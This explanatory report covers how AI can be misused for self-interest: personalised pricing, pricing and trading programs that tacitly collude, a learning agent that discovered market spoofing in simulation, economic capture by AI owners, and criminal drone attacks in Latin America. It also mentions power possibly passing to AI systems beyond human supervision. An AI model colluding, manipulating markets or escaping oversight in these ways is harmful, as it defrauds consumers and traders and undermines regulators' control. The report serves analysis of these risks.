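Personalised pricing means using information about a customer to set the price that customer sees. To learn how people respond to different prices, the seller might first show random prices to a few thousand customers and record who buys. It then uses a model to find patterns linking purchases to facts such as location, device or past orders. When a new customer arrives, the model estimates the chance of a sale at each price, and the seller picks the price with the highest expected profit.

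Suppose three people would pay up to $30, $20 and $10 for a product that costs nothing to supply. If the seller must set a single price, it earns the most at $20, making two sales for $40. The first customer pays $10 less than their limit, and the other two gain nothing. If the seller charges the three customers $27, $18 and $9, it earns $54. The second and third customers are then $2 and $1 better off, but the first is $7 worse off, so customers lose $4 overall even though most of them gain.

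*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) found much the same pattern in a field experiment with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that charged small businesses $99 a month. The researchers randomly assigned new customers prices between $19 and $399, then used the results to build personalised prices and tested those too. Choosing a better single price raised expected profit by 55%, and personalising it added another 19%. More than 60% of customers would pay less under personalised prices than under the best single price, but customers as a whole would be worse off.

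ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses buying a service with few close substitutes, so the balance could differ for groceries. Where sellers compete hard, personalised pricing can lower prices overall, because each seller can offer discounts to its rivals' customers. Those discounts would be less likely if the sellers' pricing programs were also colluding.

People who will pay more aren't always richer. Someone flying to a funeral, for example, may accept almost any fare. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Delta told US senators in 2025 that it didn't use personal data to set individual fares. Outsiders can't easily check such statements, because fares also change with demand and booking time.

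In December 2025 Consumer Reports and its partners reported that volunteers shopping at the same time on Instacart, the American grocery delivery service, saw different prices for identical items, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random, without using personal data, and soon stopped the tests. Random price tests aren't personalised pricing, but a seller would use them to gather the data for it.

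Disclosure laws are meant to make personalised pricing visible to customers. Since 2022, European Union rules have required online sellers to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires a notice saying "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". But the notice doesn't show whether the customer is getting a discount or paying extra. Showing the standard price next to the personalised one would be more useful, though a seller could then inflate the standard price to make every personalised price look like a discount.

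Customers might also use AI agents to compare prices across dozens of shops while revealing little about themselves. However, sellers and shopping platforms could learn to exploit the agents' biases, such as a preference for certain product descriptions. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit consumers' agents in complementary ways, without any agreement.

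### Trading programs and false signals

Trading programs can collude by trading less. Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $10 more than its current price, and that every 1,000 shares they buy will raise the price by $1. If they compete, each does best by buying about 3,333 shares. The price rises by $6.67, and together they make about $22,200. If they collude, each buys only 2,500, the price rises by $5, and they make $25,000. The people selling to them get $1.67 less per share, and the market price stays further from the share's true value.

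*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) found two ways that Q-learning programs could reach this kind of outcome in a simulated market without communicating. When there was little random trading by others, an unusual price movement revealed that a competitor had traded too aggressively, and the programs retaliated. In noisier markets, aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs wrongly learned to avoid them. Because they all made the same mistake, they all made more money. The second process resembles what Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in pricing programs, where high prices lasted because no program tried the best alternative.

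This evidence comes from simulations and doesn't show that trading firms' programs collude. In a real market, a new trader with the same information could enter and take some of the profit. Entry is harder if only a few firms can afford the data and computers needed.

Market manipulation usually involves giving other traders a false signal. In spoofing, a trader who wants to buy shares cheaply places large orders to sell, intending to cancel them. Other traders see the orders, expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. The spoofer buys from them and cancels the sell orders. Software can do this thousands of times a day.

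A program may also discover spoofing without anyone suggesting it, as one did in *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) when it was trained to maximise profit in a simulated stock market. Byrd then trained it with a penalty for behaviour that resembled spoofing. It stopped spoofing and remained profitable, although it earned less. A firm can therefore prevent spoofing if it knows what to look for and accepts lower profits.

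False news can have a similar effect. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread online, and the S&P 500 index of American shares briefly fell by about 0.3%. Someone who had bet $10 million on a fall could have made about $30,000 in a few minutes. Larger profits would require larger bets, which brokers and exchanges record. Manipulators therefore have a better chance with rarely traded shares in small companies, where a false rumour moves the price much further.

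### Why the law fits badly

American law against price-fixing requires an agreement between competitors. Courts have long allowed firms to watch each other's prices and respond independently, partly because a judge can't sensibly order a shop to ignore the prices next door. If two pricing programs learn to keep prices high by responding to each other, there may be no agreement to prosecute, and the owners may not know it is happening. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT about this risk, it assured them that using it to help set their prices wouldn't lead them into collusion.

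The RealPage case was easier because landlords had contracts with the same company and gave it confidential data. Even so, the judge in the tenants' case declined to treat the alleged scheme as ordinary price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. The judge instead applied the "rule of reason", under which tenants would have to prove that the arrangement did more harm than good. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the judge did so partly because landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and could reject the software's advice. But landlords who share software have less need to communicate directly, so the lack of direct communication is weak evidence that they were competing.

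Under American law, a trader commits spoofing by placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts it. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia after his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act like a decoy. If a firm told a learning program only to maximise profit and the program learned to spoof, prosecutors would have no such request to use as evidence of intent.

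Regulators could instead judge programs by their behaviour, for example by running a firm's pricing software in a simulated market to check whether it punishes price cuts. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest that this test is unreliable, since a program can appear to punish price cuts when it is only returning to its usual price. Regulators could avoid that problem by testing whether prices stay too high, but they would need to know the competitive price, which is easy to calculate in an experiment and hard to establish for a real product.

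Another approach is to hold firms responsible for what their software does. A senior Justice Department official, quoted by Fish and colleagues, told antitrust lawyers in 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance." Holding firms responsible would give them a reason to test their software, but it could also punish a shopkeeper who bought an ordinary pricing tool in good faith. It also depends on regulators finding out how the software works. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises clients to say nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might see disclosure as signalling to competitors.

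## Economic control through ownership of AI

The owners of sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer workers, and far fewer customers who earn enough to buy their products, than companies that collude on prices do. Several researchers argue that this could give a small group lasting control of the economy, and eventually of the government, even if the group never breaks a law.

The argument has four steps. First, AI systems take over most paid work. Second, income goes to the owners of models, chips and data centres instead of to workers. Third, the owners spend part of that income on political influence. Fourth, a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to serve citizens whose work and taxes it no longer needs.

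Owning a valuable machine becomes misuse only when the owners deliberately use their wealth to shut out competitors, or to block taxes and rules that would spread the gains. This is economic capture: gaining lasting control of a market, or of the rules that govern it, so that income flows to the few in control. But much of the argument would hold even if nobody meant to harm the public.

### Four accounts of how it could happen

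Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argues that people's work gives them bargaining power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Hadshar described labour as something valuable that nobody can confiscate. Large projects need a lot of it. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Someone with enough AI could attempt projects of that size without persuading so many people to join.

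AI would also make it easier to turn money into work. Today, a billionaire who wants more done has to find people with the right skills who are willing to help. With AI, the billionaire could run more copies of a system just by buying more computing power.

The profile describes three routes to extreme concentration: seizing institutions with AI's help, becoming rich enough to influence or bypass them, and making it harder for other people to understand what is happening. Seizing an institution requires a group that wants power. Concentrated wealth can cause some harm without such a group, because a government that depends on AI companies for revenue may neglect its voters even if no company planned this. But a company or country would probably need a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to become richer than the rest of the world combined.

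To gain control of the economy, a company would also need a long-lasting lead. No company earns as much as 1% of the world's income. If one reached 1% and then outgrew everyone else by 50% a year, it would still take more than 11 years to match their combined income. At 10% a year, it would take about 48 years. A competitor that caught up in the meantime would prevent the company from gaining control.

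In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe how companies that each decide to replace staff with AI could together cause mass unemployment, without anyone planning or wanting it. They expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff first, then to lay off more senior people as AI improves. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A company that kept its staff out of loyalty would lose business to cheaper competitors.

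Drago and Laine compare the result with the "resource curse". Countries rich in oil or minerals often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, partly because a government that lives on oil revenue earns little extra by educating its people. Drago and Laine fear that revenue from AI would have the same effect. Rulers still choose how to spend the money, so self-interest matters more at this stage.

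That choice can make a large difference. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource revenues, just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers in such countries set policy to stay in power, so their spending depends on the threats they see. A ruler who can use AI to suppress protest therefore has less reason to fund hospitals to win support.

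*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the least weight on anyone's intentions. It argues that governments serve the public partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and apply the law with some judgement. Competition pushes governments and companies to replace these people with AI, and each replacement removes a reason to listen to the public. People might hardly notice their loss of influence, because they could be growing richer at the same time.

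Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that the owners would stay in control. AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise, and much of the power could then pass to the systems. That would be a disaster for the public, but not self-interested misuse, because no group of people would gain from it.

Trammell and Patel's argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* relies on compound growth. Rich people tend to save more of their income than poor people and to earn higher returns on it, partly because they can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. If a large fortune grows by 10% a year and a small one by 7%, the ratio between them will roughly quadruple in 50 years. This can happen without the rich being hostile towards anyone. Families could make their position more permanent by setting up trusts that stop their heirs from spending the money.

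All four accounts depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, says that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never advanced beyond the systems of the time, extreme concentration of power wouldn't be a major worry, though moderate concentration still would.

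### How income splits between wages and capital

Capital means everything productive besides labour, such as tools, buildings, software and computers. Adding more of it can raise or lower workers' share of income, depending on how easily it replaces them. In Trammell and Patel's example, a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so extra hammers make hands more valuable. They think capital has mostly worked this way in the past, which helps explain why its share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. A robot that can swing the hammer would change this because it could replace the worker.

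Economists often describe the split with this formula:

capital income / wages = r × g^(1 − 1/σ)

Here r is the ratio at the start, g is the factor by which capital per worker has grown, and σ measures how easily capital can replace labour. As capital accumulates, its share falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which workers receive 67 and owners of capital 33. The capital stock then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. Assume that, because of competition, each worker earns what the last worker added to output and each machine earns its owner what the last machine added, and that nothing else changes.

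| How well machines replace workers | Total income | Wages | Capital income | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 67 | 33 | 33% |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 143 | 136 | 7 | 5% |
| Well (σ = 2) | 296 | 115 | 181 | 61% |
| Perfectly (σ is infinite) | 400 | 67 | 333 | 83% |

Workers don't necessarily become poorer when their share of income falls. When machines replace workers well, wages rise by 72% even though workers' share falls from two-thirds to 39%. Wages double when machines replace workers poorly, and the owners lose most of their income.

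Wages can fall if AI makes workers easier to replace after the capital is in place. If AI in the economy with ten times the capital went from a poor replacement for workers to a perfect one, total income would nearly triple, but wages would fall by half, from 136 to 67. Economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have simulated a similar path, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. In another of their scenarios, which Drago and Laine also mention, AI remains unable to do some tasks and wages later recover.

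Income from capital would go to relatively few people. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of Americans held 54% of the public company shares owned by American households, and the poorest half held 1%, according to figures in Trammell and Patel's essay. If all capital income were distributed the same way, the top 1%'s capital income would be 18% of all income at the starting point and 45% with perfect replacement. That overstates the concentration, because capital includes housing, which more people own. But Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation, because they don't help build robots.

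People can also lose income to AI companies without losing their jobs to AI. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) points out that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. A journalist may earn very little from a discovery, while a company with enough computing power can combine millions of discoveries into a product that people pay for. The paper calls for journalists, scientists and artists to bargain with AI companies as a group.

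### What current figures show

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, dominate the development of leading models in the United States, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). These developers build their own data centres or rent capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Some companies therefore own models, data centres and the cloud services their competitors need.

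Catching up with the leading AI companies is expensive. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Oracle committed roughly $300 billion to investment in 2025, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026). Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects that the whole data centre buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year.

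Investors expect much of the profit from AI to go to a few firms. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Those figures imply that the seven companies' share of the market grew from roughly 14% to 25%.

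Share prices reflect expected profits, which may never arrive. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity may need to nearly triple to justify the investment in AI, which could otherwise become the largest misallocation of capital in history. On 23 July 2026, seven big American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value, according to Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just reported much higher revenue, but it was spending more cash than it took in.

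The first step of the ownership argument, in which AI replaces workers, has barely begun to show up in national statistics. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in November 2026 that the signs of higher productivity from AI were "debatable and not large". Building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment came from abroad. Including the effect of the stock market boom, the increase was about 0.6%. Both figures measure extra spending and leave out any work that AI does.

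In July, Furman estimated that AI had added perhaps 0.5 percentage points in total to productivity since 2019, Feng reported. Productivity grew by about 2.1% a year over that period, or roughly 14% in total, so AI would account for about one-thirtieth of the increase. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on employment have been small and mixed. They find some evidence that it has affected people early in their careers, the group that Drago and Laine expect to suffer first.

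These figures are evidence against the idea that AI has already made workers dispensable, but they are much weaker evidence about its future effects. Carollo and colleagues think most of the transition is still to come. Furman suggested that only about one company in ten had worked out how to get large gains from AI. AI models have also improved faster than companies have changed how they work, so capable AI could exist for years before its effects appear in wage data.

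Evidence about the political step is mixed. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes. AI companies have a similar reason to oppose rules that would reduce their profits. But Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the American midterm elections of November 2026, while groups in favour of safety rules did well. This shows that campaign money doesn't reliably buy the result donors want, at least while voters care about the issue and most of them still have jobs. One election can't show how much the industry gains from lobbying, which voters see far less of.

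### Why owners may not gain control

Competition could pass most of the gains from AI to customers. In Drago and Laine's example, an AI system costs $10,000 a year to run and replaces an employee who costs $50,000. A company with the only such system could charge almost $50,000 a year for it and keep almost $40,000. If several companies sold equally good systems, they would undercut each other until the price was close to $10,000. Employers would then save about $40,000, and if they also competed with each other, much of that would reach the public through lower prices.

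History gives some support to this view. Trammell and Patel themselves note that the developers of new technologies usually keep only a small part of the resulting profits. Most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheaper to move, not to the railway owners. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) rejects the idea that the AI boom benefits only oligarchs, and cites research that found large gains for consumers from online shopping.

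Lower prices help less when someone has lost their only income. Railways also created work for people, whereas the AI in these scenarios leaves little paid work for them. And competition among AI sellers wouldn't stop landowners or energy companies from raising prices if AI made land and electricity scarcer.

Open-weight models make it harder for a few sellers to keep prices high. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI used such models in March 2026. But their share was growing quickly on services that send each request to the most suitable model, and customers of these services tend to be heavy users. A free alternative can restrain prices even when few people use it, because customers can threaten to switch.

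Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models will be enough to spread power. The best closed models may stay ahead, and a person running a free model on one computer can't compete with a company running a million copies. The effect of open models therefore depends partly on who can afford to run them.

Owners of AI equipment also have to keep buying new chips or they will soon fall behind, whereas a family can hold land for centuries without doing much. Advanced AI chips lose about 30% of their value each year, according to research that Trammell and Patel cite, compared with a traditional rule of thumb of 5% to 10% for capital in general. At a 30% annual loss, $100 billion of chips would be worth about $17 billion after five years.

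Taxes could spread the gains even if a few people owned everything. In the example where wages fall from 136 to 67, capital income reaches 333, so a tax of about 21% on capital income would replace the lost wages. Trammell and Patel argue that, as long as democracy lasts, such taxes should become easier to justify. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage hard work, and that reason would weaken if machines did the work.

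The main obstacle Trammell and Patel identify is that owners can move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its taxes, so the investor puts all new money into the other. With returns of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. If automation raised returns to 100%, this would take one year. Trammell and Patel therefore want countries to coordinate a tax on capital that rises with wealth. They acknowledge that this would slow growth, and that a country which attracted enough capital by staying out might become too powerful for the others to punish.

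In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) replies that the essay combines many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax. The answers matter for the 21% figure. If a tax discouraged investment or drove it abroad, the government would collect less than the simple calculation suggests, and workers could bear part of the cost.

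Kulveit and colleagues object to redistribution for a different reason. Citizens who live on government payments have little they can withhold from the government, which can threaten to cut them off. Taxing AI companies might therefore solve the income problem but weaken citizens' political power further.

Wider ownership would avoid some of that dependence, because people would receive dividends by right. Norway has done something similar by putting its oil revenue into a national investment fund, which Drago and Laine say is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But the government controls the fund, and Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that democracies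 could handle AI wealth well if they set up taxes and funds before the owners become too powerful to tax.

Ordinary investors may struggle to buy the most valuable shares. Private firms accounted for 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote, and many new AI companies are private. Governments could make it easier for such companies to sell shares to the public, or for small savers to pool their money to invest.

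Trammell and Patel also question whether people need economic value to have political power, since a group that can do serious damage can demand a say in how the country is run even if nobody needs its work. In a comment on the essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that weapons such as engineered viruses mostly endanger people, so they would be a weak threat against a state run by machines. A government might also respond to such threats by controlling its population more tightly. The objection is serious, and it makes elections and courts look like a safer basis for political power than the ability to cause harm.

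### What would tell the accounts apart

Wages are a good first indicator of whether AI is replacing workers. If companies keep adding AI and wages rise along with investment, people and machines are still working together. If investment grows quickly while wages stagnate and workers' share of income falls for years, machines are probably replacing people. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share in the United States had stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share recently rose to as much as 44% in American business outside farming, but was lower and flatter across the whole economy, so current data could support either conclusion.

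Another sign would be machines that can build and run more machines with hardly any human work. Trammell discusses how to measure this in an interview with Forethought.

The price of AI would show who benefits as models become more efficient. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods triple models' efficiency each year. If other costs stay the same, a task that costs $9 to run should cost $1 two years later. If the price falls about as fast, competition is passing the savings on to customers, but if it stays near $9, sellers are keeping most of them.

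Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Drago and Laine say the curse is taking hold when budgets start to resemble those of Norway, where oil supplies about 30% of revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it supplies 75%. Norway's example shows that revenue alone isn't enough to identify the curse, because a government can collect more from AI companies and spend more on schools and hospitals, as the optimists hope. The warning sign would be a growing share of revenue from AI companies together with worse public services or weaker elections.

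These measures cannot show whether anyone planned the result. Investigators would also need evidence of what owners did to protect their position, such as signing contracts that keep chips from competitors or lobbying for safety rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Comparing countries could also help. Economic capture is the better explanation if workers' share of income falls mainly where AI companies have helped write the rules, while the technology is the more likely cause if the share falls just as much where those companies have little political influence.

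## Armed force in private hands

A group that has gained money or control of a market can still lose it to anyone able to arrest, rob or kill its leaders. It may therefore want its own armed force, to protect what it has and to frighten people into giving it more. AI could help design and operate weapons, but a self-interested group only wants weapons that leave it better off.

### Why mass killing rarely pays

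Suppose a gang collects $200 a year in protection money from each of 100,000 people. If the gang released a disease that killed a tenth of them, it would lose $2 million a year and probably some of its own members. The attack would also bring in soldiers and foreign intelligence services, raising both the chance of capture and the penalty. Burning down the shop of one person who refuses to pay is much cheaper and more likely to persuade the others.

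The same reasoning applies to companies, which need customers, and to rulers, who need taxpayers. They have most use for weapons that they can aim at particular people and stop using once the victims give in. They can do neither with a contagious disease. The argument is weakest for leaders who are about to lose everything, because a harsher penalty doesn't deter someone who already expects to die in prison.

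A group could also threaten mass death without causing it. Suppose a government thinks a threat has a 1% chance of being real and expects a real attack to cost $10 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million, so paying a $50 million demand seems worthwhile. But if the payment encourages ten other groups to make the same demand, and the government pays them all, it will have spent $550 million. It also can't check that the first group has destroyed its weapon. AI could make bluffs more convincing by supplying plausible technical claims, though governments would presumably become more sceptical as bluffs became more common.

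Leaders can protect themselves from some of their own weapons more easily than from others. Chemical weapons mostly kill people near where they are released, so a ruler in a distant capital can safely use them on a rebellious town. In 1988 Saddam Hussein's forces killed thousands of Kurds with chemical weapons at Halabja in Iraq. A contagious disease is harder to escape. The leaders would need a vaccine or a long stay in a shelter, and afterward they would have fewer people to work for them. Losing those workers would matter less if AI took over most work, as in the scenarios of economic control, but it would still be hard to see what the leaders gained from the deaths.

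Suppliers are the most worrying exception, because they profit from the sale whatever the buyer does next. Suppose a sale earns $1 million and adds a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but the seller's risk of dying rises by only about one in 800,000, roughly the risk of a 100-mile drive in the United States. Self-interest would barely deter such a seller. Sellers of this kind do exist. The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology to several governments.

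### Biological and chemical weapons

Grey and Segerie argue that AI removes bottlenecks, so a single motivated actor might do what once took a team of experts. Developers' tests give that concern some support. Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent in July.

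Neither company claimed to have shown that its model crossed the line. Tests mostly measure how well a model answers questions or improves a plan, while building a real weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory practice. Bengio and colleagues were uncertain how much those practical barriers still hold people back. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so any reassurance from those early tests is out of date.

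The expected number of attacks depends on both how many people can make a weapon and what share of them would use it. Suppose AI raises the number of people able to make some weapon from 1,000 to 100,000. If one in 10,000 of them would use it out of hatred or belief, the expected number of such attackers rises from 0.1 to 10. If one in a million would use it for gain, the expected number of those attackers rises from 0.001 to 0.1. These shares are invented, but they illustrate why biological weapons can be a very serious danger even if self-interested groups account for only about 1% of it.

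Chemical weapons fit self-interested motives somewhat better, because a poisoner can aim them at one person. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's ruler, at an airport in Malaysia. A ruler may value a murder like that for the fear it causes among other exiles. A gang that just wants someone dead can use a gun much more easily, so AI help with chemical weapons would add little to what it can already do.

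### Criminal drones in Latin America

Small drones suit self-interested groups much better than pathogens do, because a group can buy them online, aim them at a single house or police station, and reuse them the next day.

Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) summarises a study of the same name by Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues (2026), researchers at a US government-funded terrorism research centre. They found 221 incidents involving weaponised drones in Mexico between 2021 and 2025, 27 of which were fatal, killing 77 people in total. The attackers usually dropped a grenade or homemade bomb from a small commercial drone. They mostly targeted civilians, rival groups and local self-defence forces, although attacks on police and soldiers seemed to be increasing.

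The rise has been faster in Colombia. ACLED, which tracks political violence worldwide, recorded one drone attack there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Colombia's defence ministry counted 8,395 attacks in 2025, of which 333 were "effective", meaning they hit their target or did damage, according to Al Jazeera's *'Hear them before I see them'*.

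Totals for armed-drone events vary widely depending on what each source counts. Amaya's CNN article *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America* cites about 670 that ACLED has recorded across Latin America since 2018. *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (Sainz, 2026) combines records from the military, ACLED and consultants, and counts more than 1,000 in Mexico alone.

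| Place and period | What the source counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America, 2018 to August 2026 | Armed-drone events (ACLED) | About 670 |
| Mexico, 2021 to 2025 | Weaponised drone incidents (Doctor and colleagues) | 221 |
| Mexico, 2020 to 2026 | Bombings from the air, several sources combined (Sainz) | Over 1,000 |
| Colombia, 2025 | Drone attacks (ACLED) | 149 |
| Colombia, 2025 | Attacks that hit or did damage (defence ministry) | 333 |
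| Colombia, 2025 | All attacks (defence ministry) | 8,395 |

The upward trend in drone attacks is clearer than their number, at least up to mid-2026. More than 72% of the events in ACLED's regional count happened after the start of 2025. Mexico's defence secretary said in October 2026 that attacks there had declined, but gave no figures, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones*.

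Death tolls have been fairly low for the number of drone attacks. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, cites Colombian government assessments of more than 320 attacks since April 2024, with over 225 casualties, including 17 deaths. *Uncrewed aircraft systems with explosive payloads* (2026), a paper from the United Nations Mine Action Service, links drones to a doubling of Colombian military casualties, from 464 in 2023 to 938 in 2025. But these figures must include other causes, because the defence ministry recorded no drone attacks in 2023.

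UNMAS finds that armed groups in Colombia want to hold the routes they use for drug trafficking and illegal mining, and don't seem to be trying to defeat the army. Håvard Haugstvedt interprets 44 cartel drone incidents in Mexico as attempts to force others to comply, in a study described in Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026). Even an unarmed drone can serve this purpose, because people who hear it can't tell whether it's carrying a bomb.

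Many criminal drones carry goods or cameras instead of weapons. Gangs in Brazil have flown contraband into prisons since 2014. In Ecuador, operators have tried to fly nearly 600 drones linked to organised crime to a single prison since its construction began in 2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Low-Cost Drones* (2026).

People still fly nearly all of these drones. UNMAS describes the armed drones in Colombia as mainly remote-operated and mentions autonomy only as a future concern. Amaya quotes a report of coordinated "swarm" attacks there, but several pilots could coordinate such attacks without AI. The drone cases are therefore good evidence of what criminals want from a weapon, but we can learn hardly anything from them about what AI has added so far.

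### What autonomy would add

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A drone that steadies itself in the wind or flies home when its battery runs low doesn't qualify. Autonomous weapons could let a criminal group attack with fewer pilots, without relying on a radio link, and without anyone near the scene.

The number of available pilots limits the size of a drone attack today. If each drone needs its own pilot, flying 100 at once takes 100 people. If one person can supervise 20, it takes five. If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, as assumed earlier, and one refusal can stop the attack, it goes ahead 0.6% of the time with 100 pilots and 77% of the time with five supervisors. But someone also has to charge, load and launch the drones. If that takes ten more people, the chance that the attack goes ahead falls from 77% to 46%. For a gang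 of experienced killers, who are unlikely to refuse, saving on wages and training probably matters more than reducing the risk of refusal.

The second advantage is that a jammer can't cut off a drone that needs no instructions. Criminal groups have already found a cheaper way to avoid jamming. A wire-guided drone trails a thin cable back to its pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam. Grey Dynamics' *Colombia Drone Warfare* reports that military investigators identified a guerrilla attack on a barracks in February as Colombia's first documented strike with a fibre-optic drone. By June 2026, the head of Colombia's armed forces listed wire-guided drones among the threats the army faced, according to Latin America Reports' *Colombia’s top military commander says army facing increasingly sophisticated drones* (2026). Autonomy would still remove the cable, which can snag or break, but it would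 offer less of an advantage than it would have a few years ago.

Police can sometimes catch a gunman and persuade him to name whoever hired him. A drone pilot is already harder to catch, since the models common in Colombia have a range of 4 to 8 kilometres. In Doctor and colleagues' data, nobody has tied 136 of the incidents (62%) to a particular group. With an autonomous drone, the attacker could be in another country when it took off. This anonymity would be most useful for assassinations. It would be less useful for extortion, since a gang that wants a village to pay usually wants the village to know who sent the drone.

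Letting a machine choose targets is also risky for the gang. Its members don't wear uniforms, so the software could mistake them for rivals and kill them.

### Supply, maintenance and countermeasures

Colombia's defence ministry counted 8,395 attacks in 2025, of which 333, or about 4%, were effective. If autonomy raised that share to 20%, the same number of attempts would produce almost 1,700 effective attacks. Whether autonomy could do this depends on why the other attacks failed, and the published totals don't include the reasons. Better guidance would help if pilots lost their signal or missed, but not if a bomb failed to explode or a drone dropped its bomb early because it was overloaded, a problem that UNMAS describes.

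Munitions built for delivery by drone don't seem to be scarce. Armament Research Services' *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions* reports that Mexican authorities seized 2,889 of them in one operation in Sinaloa in April 2025. That is 13 for every drone incident that Doctor and colleagues found in five years.

Skilled people are harder to replace than drones. Mexican groups have looked for former Colombian soldiers to improve how they attach explosives to drones, and UNMAS cites reports that members of Latin American criminal organisations joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to use drones. Autonomous flight could reduce the training pilots need, but a group would still need an explosives expert and a mechanic. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Doctor's research centre is looking for where cartels depend on commercial markets, logistics and technical expertise, because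 shooting down individual drones does little to a group that can easily buy more.

Shooting drones down is also expensive. Colombia plans to spend about $1.69 billion on an "Anti-Drone Shield". If the equipment lasted ten years and attacks continued at the 2025 rate, the shield would cost about $20,000 per attack, far more than a small commercial drone. Jammers are cheaper but can disrupt civilian phones and radios, and they would be least useful against autonomous drones. In many parts of Colombia, residents can only defend themselves by listening for the buzzing and running.

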